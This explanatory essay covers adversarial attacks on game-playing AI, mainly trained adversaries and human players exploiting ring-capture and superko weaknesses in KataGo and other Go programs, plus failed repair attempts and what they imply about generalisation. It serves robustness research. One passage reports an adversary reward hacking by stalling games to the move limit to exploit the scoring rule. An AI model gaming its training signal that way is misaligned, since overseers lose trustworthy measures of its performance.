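OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the full game, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unusual set of heroes, including one that can turn invisible, to exploit what it believed were the program's weaknesses.

Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to the public for a long weekend event called OpenAI Five Arena. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the aim was to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit it. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, counting as wins the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. That is mostly fair, since players often leave when they are losing, but some left before the game had properly begun.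 Without the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. One team had ten of those wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of those teams won exactly once.

The team with ten wins got them in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten particular games in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had almost certainly found something that worked. OpenAI Five's average result against all opponents was a very poor guide to its result against this team.

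According to ONE Esports, the team's players avoided group fights, spread out across the lanes and attacked buildings. They also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five couldn't break in. The players used invisibility to escape after an attack and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they could destroy it quickly because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

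Avoiding fights made sense because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles and was most dangerous in them. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical human visual reaction, and it read the state of the game directly instead of looking at a screen. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) quotes a complaint that it played "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". A team that attacks buildings in several places at once gives the program fewer chances to use these advantages.

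Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that some of the weaknesses came from parts of the program that followed fixed scripts, and that more training wouldn't fix them. He thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI Five kept learning during the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched learning off, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, while Packt Hub reports that the bots were still learning. Any learning would probably have made little difference. The Arena games, including those in which people played alongside the bots, total 10.7 years of play. OpenAI Five had averaged about 250 years of self-play a day in training, so this was about an hour's worth.

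Players exchanged ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout the weekend. The first human win came after 459 games, and three teams had won by the time OpenAI Five had played 1,000. If each of those teams had won only once by then, people won 0.3% of the first 1,000 games and 0.6% of the rest. We would expect this rise if players were learning from one another, but three wins are too few to rule out chance.

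In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman says that the community catalogued every weakness but found none of the easy exploits that affect bots programmed by hand. The results support him on how hard it was to win, since the first team to win was a professional one from Thailand and the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had a very high average rating of 6,500. But one team found a method that worked ten times in a row, even though the Arena lasted only three days. OG had tried some of the same ideas in a two-game match and lost, so being able to practise them against the program may have mattered as much as the ideas.

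### Weaknesses that Go players already knew about

Go players had also found weaknesses in programs without a trained adversary. The best known involves the ladder, one of the first tactics that beginners learn. One player threatens to capture a string on every move, and the other has only one way to escape each time. The stones run diagonally across the board until the escaping player reaches friendly stones or runs into the edge or enemy stones. The result can depend on a stone dozens of moves away, and many programs misjudge it even with thousands of playouts per move. Wu addressed this in KataGo by giving the network the result of a separate ladder calculation.

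Wang and colleagues list several other known problems. Programs sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to run out of liberties, and some play certain complicated openings badly. A few players have also had occasional success by copying the program's moves in mirror image, but this is unreliable because an ordinary good move usually breaks the symmetry.

None of these gives a person a reliable way to beat KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before they trained their adversary. Rings are rare in normal games, and many players check their ideas with KataGo, which would probably have rated the cyclic attack as hopeless.

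### What Kellin Pelrine learned from the adversary

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack himself, without computer help while playing. Like the adversary, he lures the program into forming a ring around a small group of his stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In one game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had made the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. At move 210, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it resigned.

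The table combines the results in Wang and colleagues' paper with those in *Human games*, a page on the team's website.

| Program | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| **JBXKata005** | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| **JBXKata005** | Program given 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won every game |
| **KataGo** | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| **Leela Zero** | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
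| **Leela Zero** | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo unconnected with the team, was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, which suggests a true win rate of at least about 68%, at 95% confidence. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

A top professional with nine handicap stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or program. JBXKata005 lost with the same handicap because it failed to save its group, even though Pelrine's stones around the ring had so many gaps that it could easily have done so.

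Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did, which won only 6.1% of its games. Leela Zero searched less in Pelrine's nine games than against the adversary, but he also beat it at 100,000 visits. Unlike the adversary, he could adjust to how Leela Zero played, and he is far better at the rest of the game. The adversary's low win rates against other programs therefore probably make those programs look safer than they are.

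### Who else can use the cyclic attack

Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at 6 dan when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and says its readers probably couldn't do what he did. In PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine describes the method as not trivial but not extremely difficult to learn.

Some evidence suggests that weaker players can use this weakness. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a discussion on a Go forum, one player mentions that someone ranked 5 kyu had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. Amateur ranks go from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, so this player would be about ten ranks below Pelrine. But this is a second-hand account of one success, and it doesn't show how often such a player would win.

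Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. They don't give these players' win-loss records, so the programs can't be ranked by vulnerability. But the wins show that the attack doesn't depend on a fixed sequence of moves, since these programs don't all respond alike. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine later learned a different attack and used it to beat a version of KataGo that had trained against the first one.

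### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He played each game with two handicap stones, a head start worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

KataGo therefore outplayed Shin even in the games he won, gaining roughly 14 points in the second and 7 in the third, but these gains were surprisingly small. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success for Shin, and that some analysts thought he might need six stones. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to establish that he can.

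There is no sign that Shin used a known exploit. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the second game began with a long standard opening, which Shin followed without error for more than 50 moves. By then, a quarter of the board was settled. At move 102, he cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the fight that followed. In the third game, he focused on taking territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Neither newspaper mentions a ring of stones or a group that he gave up as bait.

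The games also didn't unfold like a cyclic attack, in which KataGo is usually far ahead until late in the game. Shin never fell behind in the second game, and a computer analysis put his chance of winning the third at 95% or more throughout. The news reports describe strong, ordinary Go with a head start, though the full game records would be better evidence.

Shin prepared for KataGo specifically, studying it for months, and he remarked after the match that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This may put KataGo at a disadvantage in a handicap game. A strong human who starts 18 points behind will often set traps that only a perfect reply would defeat, while KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent will find that reply. Knowing this could help someone protect a lead, but it wouldn't help much in an even game, where KataGo would rarely be behind.

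Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, would have almost no chance against Shin, the world's best player. Yet Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin received two stones from a program and won two games out of three. If strength were a single quantity and the two programs were equally strong, these results would make Pelrine about 11 stones stronger than Shin. The programs weren't identical, and KataGo's developers had been training it on cyclic positions since December 2022, but the main difference was that Pelrine attacked a specific weakness and Shin, as far as anyone has reported, didn't.

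### Ke Jie's claim about foolish play

In August 2026, the Chinese professional Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said during a livestream that people can now beat even the best Go programs by pretending to be bad at the game. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Ke said that such wins come from finding a bug, not from real strength. He said the player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses its advantage. He added that this works even if the program gets nine handicap stones.

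The article includes no game records and doesn't say that Ke has beaten a leading program this way. He seems to be describing other people's discoveries. He mentioned that researchers used very weak programs to beat strong ones before people found they could do the same. This closely matches the history of the cyclic attack, including Pelrine's nine-stone game.

Foolish play alone is not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues tested several simple programs against it, including one that played at random, one that played along the edge and one that copied KataGo's moves in mirror image. The edge program won 45% of its games as White when KataGo played without search, but none of the programs did well once KataGo used even four visits. The opening of a cyclic attack may look foolish, but the rest takes careful planning.

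Ke also said that he would certainly have won his 2017 match against AlphaGo, which he lost 3-0, if he had known about the bug. His claim is plausible because several later programs of similar design have the cyclic weakness, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company can test it.

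## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo is publicly available, so researchers have been able to attack its repaired versions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original attack, report the most thorough tests in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They tested three repairs: extra training on positions from the cyclic attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network.

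### Three standards for a repaired program

No Go program plays perfectly, so requiring zero exploitability would be too strict a test of a repair. Tseng and colleagues use three weaker standards.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through a mistake that a person would avoid. The precise definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses the moments because an ordinary player couldn't outplay KataGo for a whole game or guess when it was about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who save a group by luck, for example by capturing stones that were already dead.

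Training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation that could train an adversary to win at least 1 − p of its games while using no more computation per move than the victim. At the 10% level, for example, the adversary has to win at least 90% of its games. Researchers can only find upper limits on this amount, since an untried attack may need less. At the 50% level, it can't be more than the computation used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

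Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues play the victim against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against an adversary than against this copy, search is an inefficient way to correct the weakness.

### Training on positions from the attack

A rule restricting passing was enough to stop the pass attack. The cyclic attack exploits a mistake in how the program evaluates positions, so KataGo's developers tried to correct it through training. In December 2022, they set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, about one in 1,250, to start from hand-written positions based on the attack. They added more positions as Go players found other versions of the attack online, and the share of games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

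The original adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million training steps, and the December 2023 network never lost to it. But Wang and colleagues had already trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new versions against two later networks. Each row of the table covers one network and the adversary trained against it. The table gives the computation used to train each adversary, including all its earlier training, as a share of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

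| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2022, before the repair** | 97% | – | 10% |
| **May 2023** | 47% | – | 13% |
| **December 2023** | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| **May 2024** | 75% | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first cost at 14%. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

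The rise from 47% to 75% gives no sign that more training of this kind was solving the problem, even though the May 2024 network had received about 4.7 times as much of it as the May 2023 network. But KataGo did not necessarily become easier to exploit, because the later adversaries had more training and may have happened to find better attacks. The researchers estimate that the two latest networks are superhuman with only 64 visits.

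In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack on the December network to its training data. That attack's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. Another adversary, which formed a larger, oblong ring, still beat the May network. Tseng and colleagues started its training from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had used in 2023. The training took 293 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the computation used for the May network, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped.

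The larger ring also worked against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained for that network had won only 27%, so the network was more vulnerable than that result suggested.

The extra training seemed to reduce the number of ways to attack KataGo. The adversary trained against the December network made nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the new adversary had to rely on a narrower attack because KataGo had learned to handle the other attacks.

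### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by training a new adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the network.

In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the position so that one of its own dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

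The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid. Offering the two stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without superko, and a person could avoid the loss just by not offering them.

The attack is much narrower than the cyclic attack. Its win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits, and it won no games against the June 2022 network, even at 4 visits. But KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions the attack creates. The adversary had probably specialised in leading one network into a weakness that others share. After he added such positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

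Partway through training, the adversary also learned to exploit a flaw in the training program. It prolonged games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it might be stalling in positions that looked won but were not. They then scored games that reached the limit as worse than the heaviest possible defeat, and the adversary stopped stalling.

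### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about. For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
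2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on computation.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% and kept losing when it did almost no search. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. As in fictitious play, it was still learning from games against old opponents, because the researchers had unintentionally chosen settings that kept the games from every round in its training data.

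In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary made little progress even when KataGo used only 16 visits. The researchers trained the ninth adversary for longer, and it could beat all nine versions of KataGo, even when they used a lot of search. Without that longer training, the researchers might have concluded that the repair had worked.

They also tested the final KataGo against two adversaries that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. One started from the same early, non-cyclic version as the gift adversary, and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

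| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ninth in the series** | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| **New, from the early version** | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| **New, from the cyclic adversary** | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The compute figures are again shares of the victim's total, which here includes the compute used to train the nine adversaries it trained against (the original and the first eight in the series). The 26% for the ninth adversary includes all earlier rounds of attack. The last round alone used under 4%.

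All these adversaries used cyclic attacks. Over the nine rounds, they mainly varied the group inside the ring. One group was very large, some included stones that the two sides could repeatedly recapture, and the last was a small diamond. KataGo had to learn each variation separately, whereas a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring was in danger.

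The new adversary that started from the early version used bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, there is still room to connect beside that stone. In a game on the team's website, under *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo makes its first bamboo joint on move 24, and a large ring has formed by move 102. In this attack, the adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, although it could have saved the ring by capturing one of many exposed stones nearby.

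The new adversaries used 600 visits against KataGo's 512, but searching more wasn't the main reason for their success. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the search to 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games. With no search at all, they won 13% to 29%.

Both new adversaries stopped improving before they could win often at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo even at 65,536 visits, using an attack that the new adversaries had missed. Testing with only the new adversaries would therefore have wrongly suggested that the final KataGo is fairly safe at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that the outcome depends heavily on where an adversary's training starts and which opponents it meets during training, but they couldn't predict which attacks would work against more search.

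The repair also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the original network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still clearly superhuman.

The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had not trained against that network. The two repairs used different training games but left some of the same weakness.

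### The vision-transformer test

The cyclic attack works against several Go programs, so something they have in common may cause the weakness. One candidate is the convolutional network, the type of neural network that KataGo uses. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant parts of the board has to travel through many layers.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, and later proposed that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive. Such a rule could work well on the groups in ordinary games but fail on larger ones.

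To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can pass information directly between any two of them. It learned by self-play, much as KataGo does. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays just below the highest level any human has reached, and at 65,536 slightly above it. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other mainly because it misplayed a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo also handled badly.

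The new transformer program was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer program took 563. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary used more than four times as much compute as the transformer program.

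For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network by self-play with similar settings. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and stayed vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which may mean transformers have a slight advantage.

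Two positions on an 11-by-11 board, both winning for Black, give more direct evidence. In the first, the stones formed a ring, and the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also reduced the error in the first position, where the estimate fell to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

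These results are good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. They don't rule out the local-rule hypothesis, because a transformer can also learn a local rule. It can compare distant points directly, but training does little to teach it to do so if a simpler rule gives the right answer in nearly all its training games. The small-board positions suggest that the group's size isn't the whole problem, since breaking the ring changed the estimate but barely changed the size.

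The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might avoid the weakness. They doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because the program was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, where there is much less to process. The transformer also had far less training than KataGo, whose June 2022 network had used about 39 times as much computation.

After ruling out convolution, they consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

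### ResTNet

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. They compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play.

A convolutional network and a hybrid network each played 720 games against the cyclic adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings. The openings came from the adversary's games against KataGo, and each had a ring already on the board. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. The hybrid did better in all 24 openings and was also the stronger player against ordinary KataGo networks.

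Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Always predicting 0, which favours neither side, would give a mean squared error of 1. The hybrid's error was 1.07, so on average it did no better than that. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which means it was often confidently wrong.

The transformer blocks clearly helped against this adversary, but Ju and colleagues didn't train the adversary further against the hybrid. KataGo's repaired networks had also done well against the original adversary but lost to retrained ones. The 23.9% is best read as a result against a fixed attack, and a retrained adversary would probably do better. Ju and colleagues suggest that training the hybrid by self-play could make it even safer, but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

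Their results also bear on whether self-play causes the weakness. The convolutional network never trained by self-play, yet it usually lost from positions with a ring. The weakness may simply come from the rarity of rings in training games, whether people or copies of a program played them. This evidence is limited because both networks were much weaker than KataGo and might have lost some of these games for other reasons.

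### Human attacks on the repaired programs

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both attack teams, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy their methods without a computer's help.

| Attack | Program | Visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gift** | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| **Gift** | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Lost every attempt |
| **First cyclic attack on this network** | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won once, after more than 20 attempts |
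| **Larger ring** | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| **Cyclic attack** | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won |

The gift attack is hard for a person to carry out because KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what follows. A cyclic attack doesn't require this balance, since it works best when KataGo doesn't search the area at all. In his win at 512 visits, Pelrine disguised his final threat against the ring as an ordinary move with another purpose. The adversary doesn't seem to do this, so Pelrine may have missed part of its method and found a substitute.

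The larger ring was much easier to copy. He mainly had to keep the group inside it small enough that KataGo couldn't invade it or connect the ring to other stones. The vision transformer was the easiest target. These are individual wins from a varying number of attempts, so they don't give reliable win rates. But they show that a strong amateur could still beat a superhuman KataGo that had trained against cyclic positions for a year.

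### What the repairs cost attackers

Defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the first of the nine rounds, KataGo's win rate against the original adversary levelled off after about 14 GPU-days of training, but training that adversary had taken 2,223. Over all nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days for defence and 5,114 for attack, or 18 times as much.

FAR.AI, the research institute behind the tests, concludes in *Beyond the Board* (2024) that new attacks require more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true of the attacks that work against a lot of search, if their earlier training is included. The adversary with the larger ring took 3,671 GPU-days in total, and the ninth in the series took 7,337. But an attacker who already has an old adversary may need very little more computation. The adversary with the larger ring took only 293 GPU-days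 beyond its earlier training.

At low search, the repairs hardly increased the training an adversary needed to beat KataGo. After about 500 GPU-days, the adversary that used bamboo joints was winning over 60% of its games against the final KataGo at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed longer to learn to exploit the undefended network, but it then quickly learned to beat much deeper search, which the new one didn't.

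None of the repaired programs is human-robust, since an amateur could find the saving move in almost all of these attacks. Search stops the gift attack and the two new adversaries fairly well, but KataGo needs more search to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program safe. They suggest looking for ways to produce varied attacks that take less compute, and trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, neither of which they tested. Variety probably matters more than the number of rounds, because each of their nine adversaries started from the one before and all nine used rings. Another option is to let the program keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker can't practise against a frozen copy.

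### KataGo networks since May 2024

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo was already starting to release larger, stronger networks then, but the team left them out because its modified software couldn't run them.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks released in mid-2026 misread complicated fights less often. It doesn't mention adversaries or rings. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new design fixes the problem, although the new networks are probably much stronger and ResTNet's results suggest that transformer blocks can help.

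KataGo's developers still describe a related weakness on their website. According to an April 2025 note in *Extra Networks*, a very small network may play badly when large groups are in danger or two groups are racing to capture each other, and Go networks in general already have this problem to a lesser degree.

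## What exploitable play shows about generalisation

KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions for more than a year, and retrained adversaries still beat it with rings. A person who had lost one such game would probably avoid losing another in the same way. This contrast is the basis of an argument about what the programs have learned:

1. Novices can learn to see when a ring-shaped group is in danger.
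2. Programs that beat the best professionals misjudge such groups.
3. Training a program on some of these positions doesn't protect it against variations on them.
4. The programs therefore learned a rule that works in familiar positions, not the general concept of a group in danger.

Tseng and colleagues similarly argue that leading Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples in which that feature decides the game.

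The claim that novices could defend against the cyclic attacks depends mostly on the judgement of strong players. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do so virtually every time, but they don't report testing this on beginners. Weak players did beat the original adversary, but beginners sometimes save a group by accident, so their wins don't prove they understood the danger. The claim is still plausible, because a beginner who can count the liberties of a row of stones can count those of a ring in the same way.

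The evidence is firmer that the programs misjudge rings specifically. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reports editing many positions from the attack so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself. KataGo then evaluated them correctly, even though the group inside was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the liberties were inside or outside the ring.

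### Two ways to count liberties

Wu's explanation gives a precise example of a rule that works only in familiar positions. He compares two ways of counting a group's liberties:

- Collect all the empty points next to the group and count each of them once.
- Start from one stone, count the empty points next to it, and add the totals passed on by its neighbours, which get theirs in the same way from the stones beyond them.

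The running total needs a correction for empty points that touch several stones of the group, but it doesn't need a record of which stones it has already included. The two methods agree for most groups.

Suppose a row of 12 stones has three liberties, each next to a different stone. A running count of liberties passed from stone to stone, east to west, never exceeds three because the row has an end. If the 12 stones form a closed ring instead, the count returns to its starting point after 12 steps and then adds the same three liberties again, reaching nine after 36 steps. A group with nine liberties usually has plenty of time to escape, but one with three may need saving at once.

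Programmers make the same mistake when their code follows connections from point to point without marking visited points. The code works on branching structures but fails on loops.

Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The running total would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to favour the more complicated method. He was over 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

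Later evidence supports only part of this account. The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness isn't limited to networks that can only pass information between neighbouring points. The rarity of rings remains a good explanation for both kinds of network. But nobody appears to have found either counting method inside a network, so the running total is still a hypothesis.

Networks can judge strange positions accurately if they train on them. In games won by the pass attack, the adversary's small network predicted the final score with a typical error of about 2 points, while KataGo's much larger network was off by more than 220. These positions didn't involve rings, but the difference shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar positions.

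*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the failure of Go programs to learn liberties and living groups reliably as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Its author had been certain that the programs would learn these concepts, since Go has so few basic ones. Wu replied that two concepts can each be simple in a different sense. For example, counting every point once is simpler to state, but keeping a running total is simpler to compute. His reply weakens the hypothesis because it implies that a learner may settle on whichever version suits its own way of computing.

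The post also describes two possibilities as of early 2023. KataGo might have had nearly the right concepts, with a few errors that extra training would remove, or it might have had so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The failed repairs make the first possibility less likely. But KataGo learned to handle the shapes it trained on, and the attacks on it became narrower. Fights around rings also vary a great deal, because the ring can be larger or smaller, the inner group can be alive or dead, and the surrounding stones may be in danger themselves. The programs therefore seem to generalise much less than people do from similar examples, but this doesn't show that they have no concept of a group in danger.

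### Practice against a frozen opponent

One could object that the attack gives the adversary an unfair advantage. The adversary played about a million games against a program that never changed, while a person who played four games a day for 50 years would play 73,000.

One commenter on the post imagines someone querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning method, then using it against the real Carlsen. The commenter considers it borderline whether that person has really beaten him. The post's author replies that players have always prepared with computers, books and friends. A player also has to remember the preparation and apply it during the game. Nobody can memorise every winning line, so the training has to produce something more compact, which players would ordinarily call a tactic or an insight.

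Kellin Pelrine learned the adversary's attack on the Go program KataGo and used it to beat Leela Zero, another Go program, which the adversary had never trained against. He had therefore learned something more general than a list of KataGo's replies.

If a program misjudges a position that an amateur would judge correctly, the mistake is evidence about how well it generalises, however someone found the position. The objection is still partly reasonable as a point about fairness, because Pelrine's method came from a search that no human could have carried out, and no professional has ever faced an opponent with that much practice against them.

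A related objection is that people might do just as badly if researchers could freeze them and attack them in the same way. Nobody can test this. The post's author doubts that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit, but this is only a guess. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge similar uncertainty about vision. People seem unaffected by the tiny image changes that mislead image-recognition programs, but researchers are still investigating whether that is true.

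Human skill may therefore have hidden weaknesses too, but the argument requires only that ordinary players can avoid this particular mistake. Freezing KataGo also can't fully explain the results of the nine rounds of attack and defence, because KataGo could learn between attacks and still lost to rings.

### Imperfect play and deeper search

Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo had to have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. A winning adversary is therefore no evidence of which concepts the program has learned. A win through a 60-move combination that no human could follow, for example, would show only that the program couldn't calculate far enough.

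This is a good reason not to infer poor understanding from an exploitability figure alone. But it doesn't affect the argument about rings, which depends on the kind of mistake the programs make. Ordinary players can see the saving move, separately trained programs make the same error, and retraining removes only some versions of it.

More search also makes KataGo lose less often, but Wang and colleagues point out that win rates alone can't show why. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more, and KataGo might also form fewer rings for unrelated reasons. Either could reduce its losses without making it any better at judging rings.

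This is why they tested fixed positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win. In ten of these positions, KataGo usually found a winning move with 500,000 visits. The other six came from games in which the adversary captured the ring only three moves later. The table shows how often KataGo's preferred move was a winning one.

| Visits | Ten positions | Six positions with three-move traps |
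|---|---|---|
| **1,600** | 0 | 0 |
| **5,000** | 2 | 0 |
| **50,000** | 5 | 2 |
| **100,000** | 5 | 2 |
| **250,000** | 7 | 4 |
| **500,000** | 8 | 5 |

In the remaining three-move trap, KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 million visits, but found a winning one with 2.5 million.

With enough search, KataGo is a much safer player than its network alone, so the conclusion about generalisation should apply to the network, not to the whole program at every level of search. But KataGo escaped none of the three-move traps with 5,000 visits, although it is superhuman in ordinary play with far fewer. Depth can't be the main difficulty in a three-move trap. The search probably takes so long because the network directs it towards other moves and rates the doomed ring as safe.

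### Meanings of "superhuman"

The original title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described Go as having been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-size board. The author changed the title, though the new one is also disputable. One commenter thought the framing was misleading because people were using a strategy that a KataGo-style training run had found with a great deal of computing power. The author replied that where a player's knowledge comes from doesn't change the score of the game.

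Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several standards.

| Possible meaning of "superhuman" | Does KataGo meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Beats the best people in ordinary play** | Yes, by the available estimates |
| **Beats every person, however they prepare** | No, Pelrine has beaten it |
| **Never loses through a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid** | No |
| **No opponent can exploit it** | No, and probably no Go program ever will |

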